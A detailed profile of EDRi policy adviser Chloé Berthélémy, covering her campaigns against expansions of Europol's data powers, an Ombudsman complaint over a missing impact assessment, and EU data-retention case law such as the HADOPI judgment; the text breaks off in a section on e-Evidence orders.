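# Chloé Berthélémy, digital-rights policy adviser at European Digital Rights

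## Education, career and role at European Digital Rights

Chloé Berthélémy is a Senior Policy Advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of non-governmental organisations that defends human rights in the digital environment. According to EDRi's *Our Team* page, she leads its policy work on law enforcement, migration and data protection, including police cooperation, cross-border access to data, and the EU's agencies and databases. Much of her job is trying to persuade EU lawmakers to give police and border authorities less personal data than they ask for, and to put firmer checks on the data they do get.

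She holds a double master's degree in European affairs from Sciences Po Lille in France and Aston University in Britain. Before joining EDRi, she advocated for youth rights at the European level. EDRi does not say for which organisation or when.

The date she joined EDRi is also uncertain. Her earliest known article for the network is EDRi's *EU Parliament's anti-terrorism draft Report raises major concerns* (2018), written with a colleague, Maryant Fernández Pérez, and published on 10 October. The byline lists her as an intern. Six weeks later she wrote EDRi's *The TERR Committee votes on its irreparable draft Report* (2018) alone. Both articles concern a temporary committee of the European Parliament with a mandate to assess how EU anti-terrorism law affected fundamental rights. Berthélémy argued that the committee had avoided this task. In her account, its members added a preamble about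 rights to a text full of measures that contradicted it, and missed the chance to call for impact assessments focused on human rights.

She also criticized the committee's request for a decryption hub at Europol, the EU's police agency, arguing that weakening encryption creates security holes. That argument is stronger against built-in police access to messages than against the hub, which the committee wanted for data that investigators had already obtained. On online content, the two members who drafted the report argued that voluntary action by internet companies had reached its limit, and they wanted companies to remove terrorist material within an hour.

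Berthélémy gave a talk on content take-downs at the 2019 Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly gathering of hackers and activists in Germany. CCC's speaker page, *Chloé Berthélémy*, lists her as Policy and Campaigns Officer. By September 2020 she was a Policy Advisor, according to EDRi's annual report for 2019 (EDRi, 2020). In October 2020, EDRi described her on its *Our Team* page as someone who "helps the policy team to develop positions" on content moderation, cross-border access to data and surveillance. By September 2021, the same page described her as someone who "leads" the work on law enforcement and data protection, including Europol and the EU's police and migration databases.

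She was still a Policy Advisor in December 2021, when C3VOC's *Chloé Berthélémy* announced a joint talk with Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, and two others. They spoke against data retention, a legal duty on communications providers to store records of who contacted whom, when and from where. By May 2023 she had been promoted to Senior Policy Advisor, according to EDRi's *Annual Report* (2023), and she held the same title in April 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Her colleagues have elected her three times, most recently in 2025, to EDRi's Staff Committee, which helps the management team run the office day to day.

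### EDRi and its division of work

At the end of 2025, EDRi had 47 member organisations, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. Members include the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association that organises the congress; Statewatch, a British group that monitors policing; and noyb, an Austrian group that brings data protection complaints. The members meet once a year in a General Assembly, which adopts the network's strategy and appoints its director. The Brussels office, which had 20 staff in April 2026, coordinates lobbying of EU institutions, while the members do most of the litigation and national campaigning.

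Foundations pay for part of this. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, has given $1.02 million since 2022 for general costs and a 2024 summit.

The policy team had seven people in April 2026 and divided subjects among them, so not all EDRi positions are Berthélémy's. Jan Penfrat leads on platform regulation, above all the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two main laws on large online companies. Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun covers artificial intelligence. In 2021, while the EU was debating its AI Act, Sarah Chander covered that subject, and Ella Jakubowska, now head of policy, led on facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. Simeon de Brouwer handles the protection of minors online, including the proposed law on child sexual abuse material. Berthélémy's expertise in platforms is narrower than Penfrat's and concerns free expression and content moderation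 under the EU's regulation on terrorist content online.

The division of work among EDRi's advisers has changed over time. When EDRi announced Penfrat's arrival in February 2019, it put him in charge of surveillance and "e-evidence", the plan to let police in one EU country demand data from a company in another. By September 2021, Berthélémy had taken over cross-border access to data, and Penfrat's entry on the staff page no longer mentioned it. Her work still overlaps with that of another adviser, Aljosa Ajanovic Andelic, who works on unlawful state surveillance and the effects of technology on migrants and asylum seekers. Berthélémy may therefore have contributed a good deal to an EDRi statement on police surveillance or migration, but attributing one to her when it doesn't carry her name would be a guess.

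### How EU law is made, and where an adviser comes in

EU laws on policing and migration usually begin at the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its guidelines normally require an impact assessment, a study of the likely effects, before it proposes a major law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then agree on the same text.

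In Parliament, the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) does most of the detailed work on these subjects. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's position, and the other political groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow its progress. Members then propose amendments, sometimes in large numbers; they proposed 1,519 to the non-binding terrorism report of 2018. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission behind closed doors, in sessions called trilogues, and agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council then vote on it.

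Berthélémy's work often involves two other bodies, Europol and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Europol supports national police forces, analyses the data they send it, and can step in when a crime affects two or more EU countries. Its officers cannot arrest anyone, so its influence comes from information. The EDPS checks how EU bodies, including Europol, handle personal data. The Commission must also consult it on legislative proposals that affect data protection.

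An adviser at an NGO has no vote on EU legislation, but she can try to influence it. While the Commission is drafting a proposal, she can answer consultations and try to find out what officials are planning. Once the proposal is in Parliament, she can send members an analysis, suggest amendments and speak at hearings. For example, EDRi published a position paper on "Prüm II", a December 2021 proposal to make it easier for police forces to exchange data such as facial images. By its own account, the paper was one of the few from civil society. The Council is harder to reach because much of its preparatory work happens in closed meetings of national officials. In practice, members voting on the final negotiated text can mostly only accept or reject it, so campaigners can do little more than publish open letters asking them to reject it.

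EDRi's network makes it easier to reach the right people. Dimitar Zagorski of Wikimedia Europe told the MacArthur Foundation that with EDRi his organisation sometimes gets meetings it could not get alone. Filomena Chirico, an official in the Commission's digital department, said in EDRi's report on 2022 that examples from across Europe make the network more effective. Both remarks were published by organisations with an interest in EDRi's reputation, one a funder and the other EDRi itself. They are still specific about what EDRi can offer officials in Brussels, which is information those officials do not have.

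### Requests for documents

Berthélémy also collects information from the EU institutions. EU law gives citizens and residents a right to request documents from EU bodies. An institution has fifteen working days to answer and may extend this once by another fifteen. It can withhold a document to protect, among other things, public security, court proceedings or a decision it has not yet taken. Someone who gets a refusal or no answer can send a "confirmatory application", which obliges the institution to reconsider. If that fails, they can take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, or to the EU courts.

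She sends many of her requests through the website AsktheEU, where the Madrid-based group Access Info Europe publishes requests and replies. Her user page there, *Chloé Berthélémy*, listed 17 requests on 17 January 2026, the oldest from 2020.

| Body asked | Requests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 9 | 4 successful, 4 partly successful, 1 pending |
| EDPS | 4 | 1 successful, 2 partly successful, 1 "information not held" |
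| European Parliament | 2 | 2 successful |
| Council | 1 | pending |
| Europol | 1 | refused |

So thirteen of the fifteen completed requests produced at least something. The labels are rough because the site normally has requesters classify their own results, and "partly successful" can cover anything from a few blacked-out names to a nearly empty page.

The first request, which was refused, was Berthélémy's letter to Europol of 17 June 2020 about the internet content referrals it had issued in 2019. According to Europol's *EU IRU Transparency Report 2021*, staff in its Internet Referral Unit identify web addresses that lead to terrorist content and send them to the company hosting it. They include an expert's assessment and ask the company to review the material. The company then decides, under its own terms of service, whether to remove it. Europol stresses that a referral is not enforceable,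 and EDRi bases its complaint on the same fact. Writing about the referrals in the draft terrorist content law, Joe McNamee of EDRi (2018) objected that a police body could get legal material taken down because the test was the company's terms, not the law. No judge sees such a decision, so outsiders need Europol's own records to check what it has flagged.

On 9 July, one day after fifteen working days had run out, Berthélémy sent a reminder asking Europol to acknowledge and answer the request. That is the last message in the exchange, which AsktheEU marks as refused without giving a reason. The label could mean that Europol explicitly refused or that she treated its silence as a refusal. Europol did publish a report on its 2019 referral work that autumn, which Riehle (2020), in *EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report for 2019*, dates to 13 October. In it, the agency described its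 own activities, which is different from giving someone else access to the documents.

She has not sent Europol another request through the site, but she later sent four requests about Europol to the institutions that oversee it. In October 2022 Parliament gave her letters from the EDPS about procedural violations by the agency. In July 2023 the EDPS released part of what she had requested about PERCI, a Europol platform. The other two requests concerned an EDPS inspection of how Europol had handled data from EncroChat and Sky ECC, encrypted phone services that police had broken into. The EDPS answered the first in October 2022, saying it did not hold the information, and had partly answered the second by June 2023.

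Berthélémy has repeatedly pressed the Commission for documents. In April 2023 she threatened to file a complaint if it did not respond within five working days about a 2021 questionnaire on encryption, and she eventually received some of the material. She also requested papers from the Commission's technical workshops on the Prüm rules, and received the reply to her confirmatory application on 22 November 2021, weeks before the proposal came out.

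Berthélémy's request about Eurodac, the EU database of asylum seekers, refugees and some categories of irregular migrants, is the clearest case of one that fed into a campaign. The Commission wanted to expand the database, and members of the European Parliament had sent the EDPS questions about what the reform would mean for data protection. Berthélémy asked the EDPS for its replies, which it sent on 14 October 2022 as a letter with an annex. EDRi then published an article saying the replies confirmed that the reform lacked evidence for its proposals and would make the treatment of migrants more arbitrary and intrusive.

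That wording is EDRi's, and a campaign group will naturally pick out the parts of a regulator's letter that suit it. But the request gave EDRi a critical assessment from the EU's own data protection authority eighteen months before the final vote in Parliament. Parliament still approved the Eurodac reform in April 2024.

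## The reforms of Europol from 2022 to 2026

Since December 2020 the Commission has proposed three reforms of the 2016 EU regulation that governs Europol, each giving the agency more data or more ways to use it. Berthélémy opposed all three, and since April 2022 she has called the result a "data black hole". The first two became law in 2022 and 2025. Parliament and the Council are still considering the third, which the Commission proposed in June 2026.

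### The 2022 mandate

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) concerned Europol's cooperation with private companies, its processing of personal data for criminal investigations, and its role in research. While Parliament and the Council were working on it, a dispute broke out over data that Europol already held.

JURIST's *EU data supervisor orders Europol to erase data on individuals* (2022) explains that the 2016 rules let Europol process personal data only on people in certain categories, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and informants. But Europol was also storing datasets so large that nobody had sorted the people in them into these categories. The EDPS opened an inquiry in 2019 and admonished the agency in September 2020. On 3 January 2022, the EDPS (2022) ordered Europol to delete data on people with no established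 link to crime. It also set a six-month limit on keeping unsorted data.

Europol replied that the order would impair its ability to analyse large and complex datasets for national police forces. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Both sides had a point. Analysts who must show that a person is connected to a crime before they examine a dataset may never find the connection, but if they may examine everything first, the police hold data on innocent people for as long as the analysis takes.

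Parliament and the Council largely sided with Europol. In EDRi's *Europol's reform* (2022), Berthélémy and Jesper Lund, chairman of the IT-Political Association of Denmark, argued that the negotiators had made the Commission's text worse. Europol would decide for itself whether an investigation required data on people outside the permitted categories, and would inform the EDPS only after it had stopped supporting that investigation, which could be years later. It could receive data from companies such as online platforms, banks and transport firms. The negotiators also removed the Commission's proposed limit on Europol's research, which would have kept it within the permitted categories of people.

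Berthélémy and Lund also dismissed the new safeguards. Europol's management board would choose the new Fundamental Rights Officer from the agency's own staff. Europol would have to consult the EDPS about new types of processing, but could start immediately if it considered the processing significant enough.

Supporters saw the same text as balancing powers and controls. After Parliament's vote, the rapporteur, Spanish conservative Javier Zarzalejos, said that the reform improved Europol's capabilities and came with an "enhanced system of safeguards" (EU Reporter, 2022). The EDPS would still supervise the agency, and people could still ask to see their data.

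EDRi, the legal charity Fair Trials and 16 other organisations asked Parliament to reject the agreement, but Parliament approved it on 4 May 2022. In EDRi's *Europol's ever-increasing mandate* (2022), Berthélémy said that Europol could now collect and share data "without much restriction or control". This claim goes further than her analysis two weeks earlier, which described several controls and explained why she thought them weak.

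The press release also said that the law would "annul" the EDPS's order. The order formally remained in place, but Europol no longer had to delete data that a national government had authorised it to keep. Wahl (2023) explains in *General Court* that two transitional articles allowed governments to authorise Europol, after the fact, to go on processing large datasets they had already sent.

The EDPS itself thought this undermined its independence, and in September 2022 it asked the EU courts to strike down both articles. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the case a year later without examining whether the articles were lawful. It held that the EDPS could sue only over a law that directly concerned its own legal position. On appeal, the Advocate General, who advises the higher court, sided with the EDPS in May 2025, as Riehle reports in *AG*. But the Court of Justice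 rejected the appeal in November 2026. In *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, a critical article on a Swedish internet-freedom site, Alexandersson (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the 2022 law was lawful, so the question at the centre of EDRi's complaint remains unsettled.

### The op-ed on Europol's lists

In October 2023, Berthélémy and Romain Lanneau of Statewatch published *Why your data might already be on a Europol list* in EUobserver. They argued that police forces across Europe collect information on a massive scale and pass it to Europol, so that people who have committed no crime end up in police files. Someone in those files can become a suspect without knowing it, which in their view undermines the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial.

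Their first example was a climate protest at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in November 2022. Dutch police compared photographs of the protest with Facebook and Twitter, then wrote to 176 people they believed had been there. Some faced charges although they had been elsewhere that day. Most of those wrongly accused cleared themselves, but the police kept their data.

The second example was Frank van der Linde, a Dutch peace activist. According to the article, Dutch police flagged him as a terrorist suspect on a technicality so that they could alert their German counterparts, and Europol received the information too. When he asked Europol for his data, the agency tried to delete information about the case.

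The van der Linde case is much better evidence against Europol than the Schiphol protest. Lanneau and Berthélémy did not show that any data from the protest reached the agency, so that example mainly concerns the Dutch police. Neither case shows how common such transfers are, although Lanneau and Berthélémy called van der Linde's "far from unique".

They wanted police to share information only case by case, and only about people accused of a serious crime. That would be much stricter than the 2016 rules, which also let Europol hold data on victims and witnesses. It could also stop police from sharing information about a suspect before anyone has brought charges, which is often when investigators need it most.

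Europol does not tell people when it receives their data, but they can ask. *How to request access to your personal data stored by Europol*, by Lanneau and Berthélémy, gives advice and a template letter for doing so. They hoped the requests would also help reveal how much data the agency collects.

### The migrant-smuggling regulation

The Commission proposed the second reform on 28 November 2023, together with a directive on the crime of helping people enter the EU illegally. National police would have to share all their data on migrant smuggling with Europol, and Europol staff could join teams from Frontex, the EU's border agency.

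In March 2025, Berthélémy and four other campaigners set out their objections in EUobserver's *Why the new Europol regulation is a Trojan Horse for surveillance* (2025). They rejected the premise that smugglers are the main danger to migrants. The Commission had blamed smugglers for more than 28,000 deaths at sea since 2014, citing the International Organization for Migration. The campaigners pointed out that the organisation also cites gaps in search and rescue, and restrictions on charities that save lives. They expected Europol to analyse the new data with AI, and feared that the results would be used to justify sending more police to the borders. They also objected that the Commission had not done an impact assessment.

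The European Commission based its case on Europol's lack of information about smuggling. National police were sending Europol relatively little on the subject, and it supported fewer cases there than in other areas of crime. In its September 2025 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that voluntary cooperation had failed and that only binding rules could replace it. It also wanted to remove legal doubts that discouraged the use of biometric data. Better information could help police find smuggling networks whatever the causes of deaths at sea, so the campaigners' argument about those causes addresses only part of the Commission's case.

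National governments were also unconvinced, and in 2024 the Council cut the proposal back heavily. Berthélémy and her co-authors wrote that the Council had torn the text "to shreds" and that Parliament was "set to follow suit".

That prediction proved wrong in November 2025, when LIBE backed the regulation by 59 votes to 10, with 4 abstentions. Berthélémy said in Equinox's *European Parliament backs Europol expansion* that the reform "legitimises the agency's unaccountable and opaque data practices", and urged the full Parliament to stop it. Parliament approved it, and the Council adopted it before the end of the year.

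The final law is narrower than the proposal in at least one important respect. The Commission had wanted to require countries to share all smuggling data. According to *With greater power comes no extra accountability* (Bellaert, 2026), a legal analysis by a researcher at Ghent University, countries must supply information when they take part in an Operational Task Force, a joint investigation with Europol. The Council began cutting the proposal long before the campaign peaked, so the campaigners deserve little of the credit.

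### How the coalition works

Berthélémy fought this reform mainly through Protect Not Surveil, a coalition that opposes digital surveillance of migrants. EDRi leads it with Access Now, an international digital-rights group, and Equinox, a racial-justice group whose director, Sarah Chander, used to work at EDRi. The coalition published a position paper, *Stop Europol's expanding digital surveillance against migrants*. More than 120 organisations, compared with 18 for a similar appeal in 2022, also asked members of Parliament to reject the regulation, calling it "unlawful, unsafe, and unsubstantiated". Both reforms passed despite the appeals.

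Each of the three leading groups usually adds a quotation to the coalition's press statements. Berthélémy tends to discuss Europol's handling of data. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now criticises the surveillance industry, and Chander talks about racism and public spending. The rest of a joint statement is the coalition's, even when the argument closely resembles one Berthélémy has made elsewhere.

Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) found in *Empowering the police*, a Statewatch report, that the 2022 law had greatly expanded Europol's powers and substantially reduced independent oversight. They thanked Berthélémy for her comments and suggestions, so although their research supports her position, it is not wholly independent evidence for it.

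### The complaint to the Ombudsman

The coalition also attacked the migrant-smuggling package for lacking an impact assessment. EDRi first wrote to the Commission about this on 7 February 2024. The Commission replied in April that it had needed to act urgently, and gave much the same answer in a second exchange that summer. On 4 November, EDRi and PICUM, a network that defends undocumented migrants, complained to the European Ombudsman on the coalition's behalf.

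EDRi and PICUM's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2024) argued that the Commission could not use urgency as a general excuse for skipping an impact assessment. The Commission's guidelines allow it to write a shorter analytical document instead in urgent cases, but it must publish that document within three months. It took four and a half months to publish the one on Europol. The complainants also said that much of the Commission's evidence dated from 2017 and 2018, so it had had years to do a proper study. This point was stronger against the directive than against the Europol regulation, because most of the older evidence concerned the directive.

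The Commission had also pointed to Europol's Fundamental Rights Officer as a safeguard. EDRi and PICUM replied that an officer who monitors an agency's work cannot replace a study of a law's effects before lawmakers adopt it. They called for the Commission to withdraw the package, carry out an assessment and start again.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 23 June 2025. The Commission answered in September that its guidelines were internal instructions, not binding law. It described a surge in migration, with more than 442,000 irregular border crossings in 2023, 17% more than the year before, and a record number of deaths on migration routes worldwide. It also admitted that its home affairs department had never formally requested an exemption from the impact assessment, so no documents on an exemption existed, and said that acting urgently had been "a political decision".

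On 25 November 2025, Anjinho found maladministration, meaning the Commission had failed to meet the standards of good administration. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) covered this complaint and two others, on farm policy and on companies' sustainability duties. Anjinho based the finding on the shortcomings in all three cases together. The Commission had interpreted urgency so broadly that its leaders could call almost anything urgent, and it had kept poor records of its reasons. The inquiry concerned procedure, so the finding did not make the Europol law invalid.

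In February 2026 the Commission replied, maintaining that it had hurried for good reasons but promising to record and publish its reasons for future exemptions. It also promised to set minimum contents for the analytical documents and to consider clearer criteria for urgency. In April it listed some criteria, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

Anjinho closed the case on 23 June 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she welcomed the Commission's overall response but doubted whether it would be enough. She called the "political context" criterion too vague. She said the promise to keep records seemed to cover only requests from the Commission's departments, while the exemptions in these cases had come from its leadership. She added that three months could be too long to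 wait for evidence, since lawmakers can finish a law within a few months. She ended the inquiry because she could not judge the new rules until the Commission had written and applied them, and said she would monitor them through future complaints.

The complaint led to some promises about how the Commission will prepare urgent laws, but not to the withdrawal that EDRi and PICUM had requested. Parliament and the Council had adopted the Europol regulation before the Commission replied to the finding. The complaint also revealed that the Commission had no written record of a decision to skip the assessment, which campaigners could not have learned from the proposal.

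### The 2026 proposal

The day after Anjinho closed the case, the Commission proposed a completely new Europol regulation. This time it carried out an impact assessment. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2026), from the board that checks such assessments, rated a draft "positive with reservations". The complaint may have encouraged the Commission to carry out the assessment, but the Commission was already planning one in July 2025, months before the finding of maladministration.

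That month, EDRi (2025) had asked the Commission to evaluate the existing law before revising it again. The Commission instead planned to evaluate the existing law and assess the new one in parallel. The first evaluation of the 2016 regulation had been due in May 2022, but the 2022 reform postponed it to June 2027. EDRi also wanted better oversight of Europol to be the "absolute priority".

The European Commission's priority was information. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it said that criminal networks now plan their operations across borders from the start, while police information remains scattered across national systems. It added that criminals use AI and large-scale data in ways no single country can match, and argued that the large-scale processing permitted in 2022 had gone from an exception to a core part of police cooperation.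 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for security and technology, said the changes would help Europe respond faster and share information more effectively.

The proposal would let national police make their data "systematically" available to Europol, partly through automated connections. Investigators from different countries could work on the same case in a Police Shared Data Space, an online environment built on a new Europol cloud. Europol would also open support offices in EU countries. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* that Europol's staff would double.

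The Protect Not Surveil coalition's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026) attacked almost all of this. In her contribution, Berthélémy accused the Commission of "rewarding Europol's misconduct" and continuing the agency's "transformation into a data black hole".

Berthélémy's charge is strongest on how much data Europol would receive. The current rules oblige countries to give Europol "necessary" information. Bellaert found that Article 38 of the proposal, on a service for cross-checking data, would oblige them to supply "any data" related to crimes within Europol's competence. Other articles keep the word "necessary", so it is unclear whether national police could still withhold anything. The duty would still be narrower than automatically copying every police file to Europol, because it would cover only the kinds of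 crime Europol deals with.

The coalition also said that Europol could process data "indiscriminately", whoever it concerned. This is partly right. The annexes to the European Commission's proposal still define categories of people. When someone moves from one category to another, Europol must delete any data that the new category does not allow. However, the EDPS warned in August that Europol could process data for an extended and unspecified period on people with no established link to a criminal investigation. Europol could therefore keep data on people who fit none of the categories.

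On oversight, the coalition objected that Europol could begin sensitive processing if the EDPS did not give an opinion within two months, or sooner if the agency considered it "urgent and necessary". Berthélémy and Lund had criticised a similar exception for urgent cases in the 2022 law. The two-month deadline could matter because an understaffed regulator might miss it and lose the chance to give its opinion before processing began. The coalition also claimed that some of the EDPS's oversight would pass to Europol's own data protection officer.

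The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, shares many of these concerns but not Berthélémy's conclusion. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reports that he supports a stronger role for the agency, but wants stricter limits on how long it keeps data and for what purposes, as well as "robust safeguards and real oversight". Bellaert also thinks the proposal fails to fix existing gaps in accountability, but sees collecting more data as "not necessarily a problem" if Europol respects the law. He suggests widening one of its powers to search national police databases.

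Europol's record makes it hard to rely on that condition. Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech-backed expansion of Europol policing agency* describes an earlier investigation by the magazine and two partners, which found that Europol had stored petabytes of crime-related data on a network that escaped regulators' scrutiny for years. Some members of Parliament wanted to pause the expansion pending an investigation. "Data black hole" is therefore a fair warning that outsiders struggle to see the data Europol takes in, but it exaggerates the lack of legal limits in the proposal.

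The coalition said that the reform allocates €3 billion to Europol. According to Computer Weekly, which gives the figure in dollars, that is Europol's total budget after doubling. The European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* puts the additional EU funding from the proposal itself at about €1.053 billion. Doubling the budget to €3 billion means adding about €1.5 billion, so the remaining €450 million or so would presumably come from increases outside this proposal. National governments would spend another €590 million over seven years, mostly to adapt their own systems.

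In October 2026 the text was still a Commission proposal (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU vill ge Europol ännu mer makt över våra personuppgifter*). Parliament and the Council may change any of these provisions. The Court's November ruling makes those negotiations more important for the EDPS, which can advise lawmakers to strengthen the safeguards but will probably be unable to challenge the new law in court if they refuse.

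## What online services must keep, hand over and remove for the police

Some of the data that national police send to Europol comes from phone companies, internet providers and online platforms. EU law already requires such companies to hand over data to investigators in other EU countries and to take down terrorist content within an hour of an order. The Commission also wants EU-wide rules on data retention and a way for police to read encrypted messages. Berthélémy has worked on all four subjects, most extensively on data retention.

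### The limits on data retention

A 2006 EU directive made companies keep metadata (the record of a call or message without its content) for six months to two years, according to Agence Europe's *Most member states want new EU legislative framework*. The duty covered all customers, whether or not the police suspected them of anything. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) annulled the directive in April 2014 because it seriously interfered with fundamental rights.

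The Court has since allowed exceptions. They depend on how much the data reveals about a person and how serious the threat is.

| Type of data | When a country may make companies keep everyone's |
|---|---|
| Traffic and location data: who contacted whom, when and from where | To counter a genuine threat to national security |
| Source IP addresses: the numbers that identify a customer's internet connection | To fight serious crime; since 2024 also minor crime, if companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data |
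| Names and other identity data | To fight any crime |

To fight serious crime, a country can also order "targeted" retention of traffic and location data, for example in certain areas or for certain people. In a 2025 survey, governments said this would hamper investigations and be hard to implement (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*). Police seldom know in advance where a crime will happen or who will commit it.

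Some countries have stretched the exceptions instead. Belgium's criteria for targeted areas cover almost the entire country, according to *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026). In France, the public prosecutor has continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994, so an exception meant for emergencies has become the norm.

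There is little evidence on how much retained data helps the police. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2020 study for the Commission in which police could not give reliable figures on how often such data had been decisive. They also cite a 2026 academic study of 11 countries, which found that crime fell a year or more after retention laws began, apparently because people felt watched rather than because police caught more offenders. This gives governments some support, but the feeling of being watched is one of the things privacy campaigners object to.

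Campaigners often propose a "quick freeze", an order to preserve data that a company already holds for its own purposes. It spares people who are not under suspicion, but it cannot recover data that a company has already deleted, and companies keep different data for different lengths of time.

### The HADOPI judgment

The most important recent exception came from a case about HADOPI, a French agency that pursued people who shared copyrighted material online. Rights holders reported suspected sharers' IP addresses to the agency, which sent internet providers several million automated requests a year for the names behind them. It warned people after a first and second violation, and could refer them to a prosecutor after a third.

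La Quadrature du Net, a French member of EDRi, challenged the system. Its case seemed strong, because in 2020 the Court had allowed countries to retain everyone's IP addresses only to fight serious crime. But on 30 April 2024 the full Court accepted the French system, on conditions. Companies must keep IP addresses, identities and other data strictly separate, so that the system can be used only to find out which customer was using a given address at a given time. The agency needs a court's permission only before the third stage, when it could combine what it has learned about a named person.

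A year later, in EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), Berthélémy and Jesper Lund doubted that internet providers met the separation requirement. They expected some governments to treat the judgment as approval of their existing laws and ignore the conditions. Governments' record since 2014 makes this prediction reasonable.

They also argued that the Court had tailored its reasoning to HADOPI. The agency knew little more than the name of a shared file, which rarely reveals anything intimate. In most other investigations, police want to identify someone because of something they wrote or did online, so identifying them can expose their beliefs or private life. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, had made the same point in 2018 in *Benedik v. Slovenia*. On this reading, police would usually still need a court's permission to identify someone. Berthélémy and Lund admitted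 that others would read the judgment differently, and warned that police now had a reason to describe a request as harmless in order to avoid a judge.

Their alternative to HADOPI's mass requests, which intrude slightly on millions of people, is less convincing. They suggested that investigators study the wider online traces of a few heavy sharers, which takes more work and would make the authorities concentrate on the worst offenders. The Court thought such methods would intrude further into the lives of the people concerned, and it feared that some online offences would go unpunished if police could not use IP addresses.

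Lawyers disagree about how much the Court changed the law. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the judgment a reversal. *The Unbearable Lightness of Interfering with the Right to Privacy* (2024), on the German-based constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, found that the judgment lowered the standard of scrutiny without openly contradicting earlier rulings. *Data Retention Laws and La Quadrature du Net II* (2024), on the same site, defended the judgment as a "necessary adjustment", arguing that retention can help combat online abuse without going beyond what a democracy needs.

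Berthélémy also requested the Commission's written submissions in the case, and had received them by 28 May 2024, four weeks after the ruling.

### The 2026 opinion on Belgium

The reasoning in HADOPI may soon apply to far more data. On 3 September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who had also advised the Court on HADOPI, gave his opinion on a Belgian law that lets communications companies retain data to detect fraud and security breaches. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he considered several of the Belgian rules unlawful because they covered a very broad set of data without properly separating it, and sometimes let companies decide what to keep and for how long.

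However, he suggested that countries could order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if the companies kept the categories separate throughout and held no more than was strictly necessary. The Court had accepted this approach for IP addresses, and his suggestion would extend it to all metadata.

Berthélémy and Lund urged the Court not to follow Szpunar. He had pointed out that companies must now hold several overlapping sets of data, one for each purpose, which increases the risk of leaks and misuse. Berthélémy and Lund agreed that the rules had become messy, but blamed the exceptions the Court has made since 2020. They also stressed that the Court has always treated storing data as an intrusion, whether or not the police ever look at it.

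Berthélémy and Lund's objection is stronger here than it was for HADOPI. Storing data separately protects people reasonably well when the only output is a name, but location records can show where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor, even if a company keeps them apart from other data. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when Berthélémy and Lund published their article on 20 November.

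### The Commission's plan for a new retention law

The Commission had not proposed a new retention law by July 2026. It had planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of the year and said a proposal could follow by the end of June. In July, EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, noted that the assessment had not appeared. Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention* reports that Jim O'Callaghan, the Irish justice minister, told fellow ministers that month that Ireland would take the work forward once the Commission published both documents. Ireland held the Council's rotating presidency at the time. He called access to data "essential for tackling serious and organised crime". In November, Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

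There are therefore no official terms yet, only what governments have asked for. In 2025 they told the Council of the EU that each country should define "serious crime" for itself, and that the law should not cover retention for national security. Some wanted the retention periods to be minimums, so that they could have data kept longer. Some services under discussion, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's IP address, promise customers that they keep no records. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* quotes one provider, NordVPN, as saying that the idea "effectively outlaws privacy within the EU".

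Mildebrath and González Vidal thought a proposal had become less certain because at least one influential government had reservations. The Court's ruling on Belgium could also change what the Commission can propose.

Berthélémy has been campaigning on this for at least five years. Lund and TJ McIntyre, an Irish legal scholar, also spoke in her December 2021 talk with Patrick Breyer. In the abstract, on C3VOC's page *Chloé Berthélémy*, the speakers predicted that 2022 would bring threats to internet freedom and chances to resist them. In 2022 the Commission did not propose an EU retention law, but national retention laws continued, and Belgium adopted the one now before the Court.

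### Handing data to investigators abroad

Retained data is more useful to police if they can get it from companies in other countries. The EU's "e-Evidence" package, which became law in 2023, lets a judicial authority in one country order a company in another to produce data (Murray, 2026, *New EU laws require Ireland to hand over electronic evidence*). Ireland is especially affected because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there.

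Suppose a French prosecutor is investigating a fraud and wants to know who owns an email account with a company in Dublin. Under the regulation, the prosecutor can sign an order for the owner's name without a judge's approval. The order goes straight to the company's designated office, and no Irish authority has to see it first. The office has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency.

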